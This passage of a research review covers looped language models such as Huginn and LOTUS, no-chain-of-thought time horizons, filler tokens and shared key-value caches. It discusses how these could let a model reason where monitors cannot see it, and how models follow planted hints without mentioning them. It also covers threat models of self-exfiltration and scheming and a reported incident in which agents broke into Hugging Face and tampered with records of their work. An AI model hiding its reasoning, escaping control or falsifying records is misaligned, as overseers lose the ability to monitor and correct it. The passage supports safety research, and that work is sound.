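Huginn has eight distinct layers: two entry layers, a shared block of four, and two exit layers. With r loops of the shared block, its effective depth is 2 + 4r + 2, or 132 layers for 32 loops and 260 for 64.

The model predicts the next token in four steps:

1. The entry layers turn each token into a vector, e.
2. The model fills a second vector, the state, with random numbers.
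3. In each loop, it joins the state and e end to end, uses a learned table of weights to shrink the result back to 5,280 numbers, and runs it through the four shared layers. The output is the new state.
4. After the last loop, the exit layers turn the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Geiping and colleagues compare the loop to finding the lowest point of a landscape by taking many small steps downhill. Each step depends on both the current position and the landscape, so the model needs e in every loop. Because it starts from a random state, the model learns to reach the same result wherever it begins. When the researchers restarted it from several random states, it followed similar paths each time.

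During training, the loop count varied at random, with a mean of 32. By the sampling formula, about half the counts were below 29 and roughly one in twenty was above 64. In a test on a model with 132 million parameters, this method gave a perplexity of 12.97, compared with 13.33 when every count was equally likely.

Sending correction signals back through every loop would have needed more memory as the number of loops grew. Huginn's training sent them back through only the last eight loops, so a step with 80 loops needed no more memory than a step with eight. The entry layers still received signals because e enters every loop.

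The first two attempts to train Huginn failed. In the first, the loops mixed the tokens together until all of them had nearly the same state. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so its perplexity was the same with one loop as with 32. A different arrangement of normalization steps and a lower learning rate solved both problems. The second failed model had a nominal depth of 132 layers but did not use it, so a high loop count alone is weak evidence of how much reasoning a model does internally.

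### Where the gains stop

The table shows Huginn's accuracy in percent on five multiple-choice benchmarks, along with its speed. Random guessing would score 25% on each.

| | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science facts (SciQ) | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Easier science questions (ARC-Easy) | 49.1 | 65.1 | 69.5 | 69.9 |
| Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
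| Continuing a description (HellaSwag) | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |
| Tokens per second | 1,327 | 726 | 380 | 201 |

Going from 16 to 32 loops nearly halved the speed and changed every score in the table by less than one point, with a slight drop on science facts. Extra loops helped more with math. When Huginn could write out its working, it solved none of the grade-school word problems in GSM8K with one loop and about 42% with 32. A version made by averaging weights from late in training scored 46.9% with 32 loops and 47.2% with 64. According to Geiping and colleagues, performance typically levels off at around 64 to 72 loops.

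The useful number of loops also depended on how many solved examples the prompt contained. On the harder science questions, accuracy leveled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question. It leveled off at about 20 loops with one solved example, and at about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

To separate the effect of looping from that of the training data, the researchers trained a twin that ran the shared block only once. After training on 180 billion tokens, the twin solved 2.2% of the math problems and Huginn solved 10.2%. But the twin ran eight layers per token, while Huginn averaged 132, so this comparison doesn't show that looping is a good use of computation.

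An early version of OLMo 2 32B, an ordinary open model, is a fairer comparison because it took roughly as much computation to train as Huginn. Under the same test conditions, Huginn scored slightly higher on math problems with written working (34.6% versus 32.4%) but far lower on academic subjects (31.4% versus 59.5%). Huginn's training data was weighted heavily toward code and math, which probably explains part of the difference. The rest is consistent with results from fixed-loop models, where repeating layers helps more with reasoning than with knowledge.

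### Depth as a setting

An operator can change Huginn's loop count between requests, so the model has no single depth. By the NLS formula, its depth is about 10,700 with 32 loops and 21,000 with 64. Among open models that use a chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, so Huginn is below that limit with 32 loops and above it with 64. A depth figure for such a model is of little use without the highest loop count its operator allows.

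A stopping rule can also set the number of loops. After each loop, Geiping and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the next token with those from the previous loop, and stopped when the difference fell below a threshold. Questions about moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high school math. Early stopping did not significantly change quality in conversation, but it lowered accuracy on math word problems from 46.6% to between 44% and 45%.

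Huginn was not trained to treat tokens differently, since every token in a training text went through the same number of loops. Yet in one unsafe question, the states for the key words, "really wronged", converged especially slowly.

An operator who expects harder problems could raise the number of loops, and some AI safety researchers fear that companies will. Whether this would help depends on how well the model works with more loops than it was trained on.

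### Running more loops than in training

The clearest positive evidence comes from small models that do a single kind of task. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trained four-layer models from scratch on an invented world of 200 entities connected by ten kinds of relation. The models learned facts like "the performer of 'Imagine' is John Lennon" and "the spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono", then had to answer questions that chained such facts together, without writing anything before the answer.

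Training started with two-fact chains and added longer ones each time the model reached 95% accuracy. A model trained with eight loops learned chains of up to 16 facts. It did poorly on longer chains when it still ran eight loops, but with extra loops it could follow chains of up to 24. Extra loops took a model trained with six from 13 facts to 17. Models trained with four loops or fewer gained nothing from extra loops.

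Kohli and colleagues trained all the models on chains of up to 12 facts. Models trained with six loops could handle chains of up to 14 facts, and those trained with eight loops could handle up to 19. A model trained with a random number of loops between two and eight also reached 19, so the maximum number of loops in training seems to matter more than the average.

The model trained with random loop counts stopped improving after about 15 loops. On every task, the right answer's margin over the next-best one rose to a peak and then declined as loops were added, which the researchers call overthinking. The decline was slower after training with random counts. Feeding the input back in at every loop, as Huginn does, did not prevent the decline.

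Three other studies of narrow tasks found similar limits:

- Shapiro (2026), in *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, trained a model to do one step of a task per loop. It stayed at or above 70% accuracy for problems of up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times as many as in training.
- *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a block that learned with three loops to work out which points in a four-point chain are connected. With six loops it solved 16-point chains perfectly, but with fewer or more than six it failed.
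- *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) tested binary addition. Some training runs produced models that could add much longer numbers than they had seen, while others with the same setup failed soon after the training length.

The evidence suggests that running more loops than a model was trained with mostly does not improve its predictions on ordinary text. *ARLoop* (2026) trained models with up to four loops and used attention residuals, which give each loop its own learned weights for combining earlier results. It also trained these weights for loops five to eight, which should have made the extra loops easier to use, but perplexity still did not improve after the fourth loop at either model size. Ouro and Parcae showed the same pattern.

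Huginn is more stable but benefits no more from extra loops. On the harder science questions, it scored 37.9% with 32 loops and 37.4% with 1,024 (an effective depth of 4,100 layers). Scores in between varied only within the test's normal noise. By design, its state usually stops changing after enough loops, and more loops then can't contribute much.

This suggests a tension between stability and extrapolation. A loop that settles is safe to run for longer but gains little from it, while one that takes a new step each time can go further but may overshoot the answer. In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) studied when a loop settles on a state that is both stable and useful. He proved that a loop can't reliably settle on different results for different inputs unless it receives the input again each time. Repeating the input and normalizing outside the block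 together make stable, input-dependent results possible. In small models trained on chess, sudoku and a running-sum task, performance followed the theory's predictions.

On this evidence, raising the loop count after training might extend a procedure the model has already learned well by about half, but it would not enable a model trained with a few loops to plan for hundreds. To get useful depth at 200 loops, a developer would probably need to include loop counts near 200 in training.

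### Converting an ordinary model

That training can start from an existing model. In *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025) converted TinyLlama, OLMo 2 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, three ordinary models with about a billion parameters each, into recurrent-depth models. Of TinyLlama's 22 layers, they used the first four as entry layers and the last four as exit layers, looped the eight just before the exit layers, and dropped the other six. The converted model had about 73% of the original's parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary.

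The converted model then needed more training to work as a loop. McLeish and colleagues raised the average loop count gradually, which saved computation because the early training steps ran fewer loops. Removing layers had damaged the model's general language ability, so they first trained it on 26 billion tokens of ordinary web text and then on 26 billion tokens that included math and general instruction data. The table compares the converted model with the original TinyLlama after the same training. Scores are in percent.

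| | Converted, 1 loop | Converted, 32 loops | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 26.5 | 51.2 | 45.2 |
| Harder math (MATH) | 9.7 | 14.2 | 12.8 |
| Harder science questions | 31.6 | 37.7 | 36.5 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 36.2 | 44.8 | 44.4 |

The converted model averaged four loops in training, for an effective depth of 40 layers. With 32 loops, its effective depth is 264, twelve times that of the original. The gains on math are modest for such an increase in depth. Without the first 26 billion tokens of web text, the converted model did about as well on math but worse than the original on general questions.

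Conversion also reduced the training needed. A looped model that started from Llama's weights outperformed one that started from random weights throughout 120 billion tokens of training. McLeish and colleagues extrapolated the two curves and estimated that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion tokens to catch up. Nanbeige's developers, who had the resources for long training runs, preferred to loop from the beginning. The two results are compatible if conversion gives an early advantage that disappears with enough training.

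Shapiro made an even smaller change to convert Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. Training 6 million added parameters while leaving the original weights alone worked about as well as retraining the whole block of 180 million (83.8% versus 84.0% accuracy). With one loop, the converted model still did as well as the original on a set of science questions. All of this work used small models, and McLeish and colleagues say that the method needs testing at larger scales. They also say that extrapolation to problems harder than those in training is unsolved. But if conversion works in larger models, the layer count of an open model won't limit how deep someone else can make it.

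### How shared caches lengthen the hidden path

The loop count limits how much a model can compute before it produces a token. Whether it also limits hidden computation over a whole text depends on the key-value cache.

If a model runs ten loops per token and keeps a separate cache for each loop, the third loop at one token attends to what the third loop stored at earlier tokens. Information can move to later tokens but never back to an earlier loop, so the longest chain of computation between readable tokens is ten loops, however long the text is.

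Ten caches take a lot of memory, so suppose the model has room for only five. Loop 6 then overwrites what loop 1 stored, loop 7 overwrites loop 2, and so on up to loop 10, which overwrites loop 5. When the next token starts its first loop, it looks in the first slot and finds the previous token's sixth loop. It builds on that result for five more loops, and its own sixth loop is then available to the first loop of the token after it. Each new token therefore adds five loops to the longest path:

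longest path = 10 + 5 × (tokens − 1)

| Tokens generated | Ten separate caches | Five shared slots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 loops | 10 loops |
| 2 | 10 loops | 15 loops |
| 100 | 10 loops | 505 loops |
| 1,000 | 10 loops | 5,005 loops |

With Huginn's four-layer block, 5,005 loops would be about 20,000 layers in sequence, compared with 44 for ten loops with separate caches. The argument of Korbak and colleagues relies on reasoning having to pass through visible tokens. The model would still write a visible token after every ten loops, but its reasoning would no longer have to pass through those tokens. The path grows only while the model generates text one token at a time. When the model reads a prompt in parallel, all tokens go through the first loop together, before any later loop has been computed for it to draw on.

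Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn this way with 4, 8 and 16 slots. They note that sharing makes the computation deeper than the number of loops. Early stopping can have the same effect, because a token that stops early leaves some caches empty, and later tokens then read its deepest available entry. They also tried starting each token from the previous token's final state instead of a random one, which carries results forward even more directly and saved one or two loops per token.

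It is less clear how much reasoning uses the longer path. Huginn's training processed all tokens in parallel, so the model could not learn to use one. With 32 loops, sharing cache slots made almost no difference to its math score (46.6% with separate caches and 47.1% with four slots). But *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports a large benefit from sharing at low loop counts. With six loops, Huginn solved 3.7% of GSM8K problems with separate caches and 11.5% with a single shared slot. With nine loops, the scores were 12.4% and 25.3%, and by 16 loops they were within about two points of each other.

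The simplest explanation is that a new token gets more finished results from earlier tokens when it can read the output of their last loop right away. This helps little once the states have had enough loops to settle. The longer path can still carry useful results in a model that wasn't trained to use it, and a model trained with a shared cache might learn to use it much better.

*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that separate caches for many loops can make a model impractical on devices with little memory, which gives developers a strong reason to share a cache across loops. With 32 loops, Huginn needs as much cache as a 132-layer model. If its loops shared a single cache slot, it would need only as much as an eight-layer model.

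Models differ in how well they work when loops share a KV cache. Nanbeige4.2 keeps a separate cache for each loop. Ouro normally does too, and needs special fine-tuning to work well with one shared slot. According to *Looping Deeper Without Growing the KV Cache* (2026), models with a fixed loop count generally collapse if every loop reads only the last loop's entries, while models trained with random loop counts can do this without loss. The paper's own model shares its cache this way.

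*BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) attributes whether a model works with a shared cache to whether its state settles in the same place with and without sharing. Training with random loop counts makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Parcae still fails. The training that makes the loop count adjustable therefore also tends to make cache sharing possible, and sharing creates a path of hidden computation that grows longer with the text.

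Some forms of cache sharing between loops keep serial depth bounded. In *Architectures and KV Replay for Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (2026), only selected loops write to the cache, and later loops reuse those entries. Each loop reads only entries written by itself or an earlier loop, so results from later loops never feed into earlier ones. This performed nearly as well as separate caches. In *LoopFold* (2026), keeping only the first entries at each depth reduced storage from seven caches to five and raised perplexity slightly, from 7.62 to 7.68. With these designs, developers can save memory without giving up the limit on serial depth.

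### Can anyone read the states between loops?

Geiping and colleagues acknowledge the concern that reasoning in internal states is harder to oversee than written reasoning. They reply that ordinary transformers also compute in their middle layers, and that methods for studying those layers should work on loops too.

The researchers plotted how each token's state changed from loop to loop. Many states moved toward a point and stayed there. Others circled, such as the state for the "3" in a math problem, and some drifted steadily in one direction. The researchers suggest that the model might use circling to help with arithmetic and drifting to count loops, but they did not test either idea. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns against interpreting such patterns without experiments that change the state and check whether the output changes as predicted.

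Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for intermediate results in Huginn's states. They turned the states into words in two ways. The logit lens converts a state directly into token scores, as if it were the model's final output. The coda lens first sends the state through the two exit layers.

Which lens worked depended on the layer. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships" for an arithmetic problem, while the coda lens gave digits from the same vector. After the first layer, the logit lens gave digits and the coda lens gave general words such as "answer". Someone monitoring the model with only one lens could easily conclude that a state contained nothing of interest.

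The researchers then took 67 short problems that Huginn had answered correctly without writing any steps. For 2 × 3 + 1, a model that reasons step by step should first arrive at 6 and then at 7. But both numbers rose in the rankings together during the early loops, and the final answer was usually ahead. Lu and colleagues found little evidence of a readable chain of thought in the loops, though they don't rule one out. The problems may have been too easy to need one, and Huginn gets only 19% of such problems right, so it may do little reasoning on them.

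On the harder problems in GSM8K, Huginn's score without written steps rose from 3.1% with four loops to 4.9% with 32, then stayed about the same up to 256. With written steps, it scored at least 24.9%. In this model, more loops have mostly improved written reasoning, and they are a poor substitute for it.

Later work has been somewhat more encouraging. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, the result of a 30-hour research sprint, again found that Huginn's states were readable through the exit layers. For 732 + 359, the model's guess for the third digit changed from 0 to 9 between loops 22 and 23, giving the correct answer, 1091, though this doesn't explain why the guess changed.

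Kohli and colleagues found intermediate steps in their small models. Once a model had learned to combine facts, the logit lens showed the linking entity ("John Lennon") before the final one ("Yoko Ono"). An ordinary eight-layer transformer also found the linking entity, but it couldn't complete the second step with facts it had never combined in training. The researchers think it had stored those facts only in its lower layers, which the computation had already passed. A looped model runs the same layers again, so it can still use the facts.

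*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) studied models that reason in vectors instead of written tokens. Where the models needed those vectors to get the right answer, the researchers could recover the expected steps in 65% to 93% of cases. They found a verified explanation for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is a drawback for overseers, who most want explanations of unexpected behavior.

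Adjustable models may be easier to read than other looped models because of how they are trained. When the loop count varies at random in training, any loop might be the last, so the exit layers must learn to turn the state after each loop into a sensible prediction. An overseer could run the exit layers after every loop to see what the model would output if it stopped there. Training with a fixed loop count doesn't require the intermediate states to be decodable in this way. Lu and colleagues' findings fit this argument, because the vectors that decoded best through the exit layers were the ones that Huginn passes to them at the end of a loop.

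But training only requires the exit layers to recover the next token. The state may also hold intermediate results or plans that don't affect the exit layers' output until they are used in a later loop or for a later token. The argument is also weaker for the first few loops, because Huginn rarely stopped after so few loops during training. To find out whether a decoded word is part of the model's reasoning, researchers would have to change the state that produced it and see whether the answer changes accordingly. Lu and colleagues and the research sprint both leave that experiment on Huginn to future work.

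## How much reasoning without text added depth buys

Huginn solved few math problems without writing out its reasoning, however many loops it ran. The largest models can do far more in a single forward pass, and researchers measure this by making them answer immediately. This works even on models whose design is secret, but it is hard to tell how much of the ability comes from depth.

### Making a model answer at once

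To test a model without a chain of thought, researchers switch off its reasoning mode and ask for only the answer. Some also write the start of its reply, such as "Answer:", so the next token has to be part of the answer. One-token answers work best, because a model writing a long answer, such as a program, can work out parts of it along the way.

*Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) used tests like this to estimate the no-CoT time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought. Length here means how long the task would take a person. The public part of the test suite has 31 benchmarks with short answers and six with longer ones. They range from arithmetic, sudoku and competition math to spotting sabotage in a record of an AI agent's actions. The researchers corrected the scores for lucky guesses, gave each benchmark equal weight and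 fitted a curve that relates success to task length:

odds of success = (horizon / task length)^s

Odds are successes per failure, so they are one to one when a task is as long as the horizon. The exponent s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 18.7 minutes and s = 0.55, the curve predicts success on 80% of tasks that take a person 1.5 minutes and about a third of those that take an hour.

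OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, Gould and colleagues forecast that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Horizons would then be doubling roughly every 12 to 18 months.

### A horizon the tests can't pin down

GPT-6 Astra probably passed the 2028 forecast in September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the *Think Fast* group, ran that paper's public benchmarks on the model, which scored at least 98% on ten of the 37. The model failed so few of the longer tasks that the curve used to estimate its time horizon was almost flat. The estimate for the short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours, with no meaningful upper limit.

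The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. When a reader asked what evidence supported the assumption, the researchers replied that Astra already fails many puzzles that take people only minutes, so it would almost certainly fail much longer ones. But the median estimate varied from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours, depending on how many imaginary benchmarks they added and how long the tasks were. When they instead removed the benchmarks that had become too easy, they got about 9 minutes. Their overall judgment is 15 to 40 minutes, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes from math alone.

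Results on individual benchmarks are more informative than the combined figure. The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the last row, which gives the share of sabotage caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Astra | Astra's horizon on this benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63 | 100 | Too easy to measure |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 | Too easy to measure |
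| Competition math | 39 | 77 | 24 minutes |
| Abstract patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 | 6 minutes |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 | 1.2 minutes |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 | 15 seconds |
| Spotting sabotage from actions | 56 | 54 | 2.6 hours |

A short-answer horizon of 20 minutes doesn't mean that a model can do 20 minutes of consecutive thinking in its layers, because tasks that take people longer don't always require more consecutive steps. Astra's longest measurable horizon is for spotting sabotage, where it did no better than GPT-5.5. A person needs hours to read long records, while a transformer reads all the tokens in parallel. KenKen and sudoku take a person little time, but solving them usually means following one deduction to the next, because every number restricts the others. On the 16 benchmarks that gave a usable horizon, Astra's median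 was only two to three minutes, though this leaves out the tasks it found easiest.

Astra has still improved a lot on chained tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and two smaller open models, when they had to answer directly, could not carry out more than six steps of looking up a value and combining it with a running result. On a simpler task, Astra followed chains of ten lookups without an error. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* reports that Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on questions that chain facts about the world, but was still bad at some of them.

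How researchers ask for the answer also affects the result. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a model may not use its full ability when it has to reply immediately, or may deliberately do badly. Training it on the test tasks would avoid this problem but could also teach it new skills. The researchers told Astra, but not the earlier models, to answer from immediate recall, which improved its results. They doubt that this prompt distorts the comparison, but they did not report GPT-5.5's scores with it.

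### What 1.3 times the layers goes with

*Think Fast* also compared open models with different numbers of layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, whose author worked on the study, a model needs only 1.3 times as many layers to double its time horizon. As a formula, this is

horizon ∝ layers^2.64

because 1.3^2.64 is 2. Doubling the layers would multiply the horizon by 2^2.64, or about 6.2. A model with GPT-5.5's horizon of 3.0 minutes would reach almost 19 minutes.

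That is very close to the 18.7 minutes estimated for Astra, but the match means little because the estimate for Astra depends on ten imaginary benchmarks and the interval for GPT-5.5 is wide enough to include any of the estimates for Astra up to an hour. The post's author also warns that the comparison behind the 1.3 figure had several confounders and that the team isn't very confident in the exact number.

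Model size is a confounder because deeper models tend to be larger. In Redwood Research's comparison of open models, depth grew with active parameters to the power 0.26. By that relationship, a model with 1.3 times the depth of another typically has about 2.7 times as many active parameters, and one with twice the depth has about 14 times as many. Larger models can also recall more facts and have usually had more training compute. Comparing models by depth alone attributes the effects of all these differences to the layers. The sixfold increase is therefore better understood as the increase that tends to accompany twice the layers and everything else developers change when they build a bigger model.

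More depth does not always improve ability. In Jin and colleagues' pointer tests, doubling the layers within one model family made almost no difference. To measure the effect of depth alone, researchers would have to train models with the same number of parameters on the same text, vary only their shape, and test them without a chain of thought. The experiments on model shape described earlier mostly measured loss or ordinary benchmark scores.

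There is even less reason to apply the figure to loops. A second pass through the same layers adds no weights and hardly any knowledge. By Schwethelm and colleagues' formula, it is worth about as much as having 1.38 times as many layers. If the rule for layers held for this equivalent number, a second pass would multiply the horizon by about 2.3 instead of 6.2. This is only an illustration, since their formula describes loss rather than reasoning. Huginn gained very little from extra loops on math when it had to answer without written steps. The post on Astra also predicts that loops will raise the horizon more slowly than added layers would.

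### More tokens without more depth

A model can also do more computation without extra layers or writing out its reasoning when researchers place meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, between the question and the answer. These filler tokens are a practical version of the blank padding in the theorems on depth, which lets a model compute more in parallel but adds no serial steps.

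In 2023, researchers replaced the chain of thought in commercial models with filler dots and found no benefit. Small models could learn to use filler, but only with special training. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that Claude Opus 4 and other recent models benefited from filler without such training, and that repeating the question could also work. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on Greenblatt's three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Redwood Research's figure of 34% for such questions therefore already includes the benefit of filler.

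Greenblatt had also measured how well models solve competition math problems in a single pass, and *Think Fast* includes a math benchmark named after him. Astra solved 77% of these problems without filler, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5. Adding 500 counting tokens raised Astra's score by 12 points. On strategic scheming questions with numerical answers, however, adding ten counting tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

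Brauer and colleagues studied the internals of two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. One task was to solve a small system of equations in which each value depended on an earlier one. Filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi's from 18% to 36%. The researchers then used the logit lens on DeepSeek to see where each intermediate value appeared. Without filler, the values appeared at the answer position in successively higher layers. With 25 dots, they appeared in the same order of layers but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the token that stated it. The dots thus seemed to give an ordinary forward pass more positions to compute in, rather than working like a written derivation.

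To check that the model used these values, the researchers swapped the stored keys and values at the dots between pairs of questions. In questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", they kept the number to be added and changed the fact. With 100 dots, the answer to the other question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. A second language model, shown the tokens the logit lens had found at the dots, recovered the intermediate values 82% to 94% of the time. So, at least for tasks that split neatly into steps, researchers could read the computation from the model's internal states even though it did not appear in the text.

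Filler tokens may improve answers for reasons other than extra parallel computation. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models with up to 17 kinds of filler and found improvements of up to 13 percentage points. The best filler varied with the model, the task and the number of solved examples in the prompt. In one multiplication test, filler helped even when the researchers blocked it from attending to the question, so the gain could not have come from the filler tokens processing the question. The filler may have helped by shifting the model's attention or the positions of other tokens. The gains from filler were much smaller than those from a written chain of thought.

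Baherwani and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4.5 a hidden second goal, which was to make its answers meet a simple arithmetic condition while it did its main task. Filler helped it meet the condition without losing accuracy on the main task. The setting was artificial, and the researchers don't claim that filler would hide real misbehavior. But the result shows that a model's ability to act on unwritten reasoning depends on how many tokens it has as well as how many layers, so a test without filler can underestimate that ability.

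### LOTUS, a looped model that skips the working

Filler and loops can complement each other, because one adds parallel computation and the other adds depth. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, combined them in LOTUS, a method for training an existing model to replace written working with loops. It answers a math problem in three stages:

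1. The model reads the question and stores it in the key-value cache.
2. It runs six loops over 150 blank positions after the question, in six blocks of 25, with one block for each step of a solution. Each loop starts from the result of the last.
3. It writes the answer while attending to the final vectors at those positions.

During training, the model had to predict the matching token of a written solution at each blank position, and it also had to get the answer right. At inference, it never turns the blank positions into words.

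Fan and colleagues trained three models on 385,000 examples and tested them on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems also used to test Huginn. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Answer only | LOTUS | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 19.1 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |

In the largest model, LOTUS recovered about 95% of the improvement from writing out steps. Earlier methods for reasoning in vectors had fallen further behind written steps as models grew, and the best one compared at this size reached 62.3%. On three other sets of math problems, LOTUS averaged 63.9%, compared with 62.1% for written steps, though it did slightly worse on the hardest set.

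Looping was also faster than writing out the steps. The 3B model spent 133 milliseconds on the loops, compared with 339 on writing the steps as short formulas. When the steps were full sentences, looping took 141 milliseconds and writing took 964, with almost equal accuracy. This speed gives developers a commercial reason to want looping to work in larger models.

Versions of the 3B model trained with two, four and six loops scored 14.6%, 52.6% and 70.0%. A model that gave only the answer, with no loops or blank positions, scored 38.3%, much better than the two-loop version, so part of the rise must come from the training method failing when there are few loops. The blank positions mattered too. With one position per step instead of 25, accuracy was 49.7%. The results show that depth, blank positions and suitable training can together replace short written solutions, but not how much depth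 contributes by itself.

Nearly all the problems in the LOTUS experiments take six steps or fewer, and the researchers chose the number of blocks to fit. Running a seventh loop lowered the score slightly, to 69.3%. Training also requires a worked solution for every problem, with its steps matched to the blank positions. The experiments don't compare LOTUS with a model that writes thousands of tokens, tries several approaches and corrects itself, which is how current models solve hard problems.

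LOTUS is easier to read than most models that reason in vectors. When the researchers converted its final vectors into tokens, the top choice matched the written solution 71% of the time, probably because training pushed the vectors to match written solutions. Without any such training signal, the looped model still scored 63.3% on answer accuracy, so a developer who cared only about answers could drop the signal and lose less than seven points.

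### Tasks that force a model to write

The tests so far measure what models can do silently. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind instead tested whether a model that needs its chain of thought can hide what it is doing. They gave Gemini models difficult multiple-choice science questions and planted a hint to a wrong answer in the surrounding data. A simple hint stated the answer. A complex hint gave a rule for calculating it, and the researchers had checked that the models could not reliably do the calculation without writing.

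The models often followed simple hints without mentioning them. They followed complex hints hardly more often than they would have picked the same wrong answer by chance, and when they did follow one, they usually showed the calculation. The researchers concluded that a chain of thought can merely justify an answer the model already has, but has to contain the actual reasoning when the model can't get the answer without it.

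Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on eleven models from six families. Models secretly followed simple hints 3 to 38 percentage points more often than chance. With complex hints, most models were close to chance. A model that doesn't know the answer may be more likely to follow a hint, so they also tested each model only on questions it could answer correctly by itself. This roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints.

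Short deductive puzzles, like multiplication, force some models to write but not others. Most of the eleven models could solve the puzzles silently, but gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, needed to write. On multiplication, GPT-5.5 could do only some of the problems silently and lost 44 to 56 percentage points of accuracy without writing, while Claude Opus 4.8 lost at most 12. A safety argument that relies on a task being too hard to do silently must therefore be retested for each new model.

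The experiment also does not show why models ignore complex hints. They may be unable to work the hints out, or they may be less willing to act on a planted answer after having to reason about it in writing. A model that has to reason in writing can still do so in a way that a monitor misses, as the title of *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) indicates.

### How much thinking does harm take?

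Whether a few minutes of silent reasoning is dangerous depends on what a model could do with it. Sheffield and colleagues argue that the acts they worry about most need a lot of serial thought. Their examples are an AI setting up unauthorized copies of itself inside its developer's systems, performing well in training to gain power later, and plotting to disempower humanity. A model can consider many strategies at once, but eventually it has to choose one, find its weaknesses and revise it, and each revision depends on the one before.

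The benchmark results give this argument some support. Astra's short horizons on sudoku and KenKen suggest that it is still weak at problems where each deduction depends on the last. Reliability is another obstacle, because Astra succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about a minute and a half, according to the estimate that puts its horizon at 18.7 minutes. A plan that needed ten silent steps of that length, and failed if any step did, would work about 11% of the time. But those odds may be enough for a model that runs millions of times, if failed attempts go unnoticed.

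Sheffield and colleagues also accept that some harmful acts need little hidden reasoning. A model may need only one quick judgment to give a deliberately poor answer or to decide not to report a flaw it has noticed. Even strategic questions don't always require long reasoning. On a benchmark of open-ended questions about strategic scheming, Astra scored 85% without a chain of thought, compared with 36% for GPT-5.5, although the benchmark has only 97 questions.

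Readers of the post on Astra's horizon disagreed about what this means for oversight. One argued that a few minutes are enough for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to explore escaping, and that a model could repeat such thoughts any number of times. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for serious long-term planning or for getting past good monitors, if AI companies are competent, but found the trend very worrying.

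An ordinary transformer can't build a long chain of hidden reasoning by repeating short ones, because results can return to the lower layers only through text. This protection would be much weaker in a looped model whose loops share a cache.

But a model may not need to finish its plan before it acts. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with the records of their own work. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* concludes from this that a model needs less hidden reasoning to escape oversight than its author had thought, because a small first step might give the model more time to think unobserved. Estimates of how much depth this would take are still very rough.

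## GPT-6 Astra: reported looping, measured monitorability and calls for disclosure

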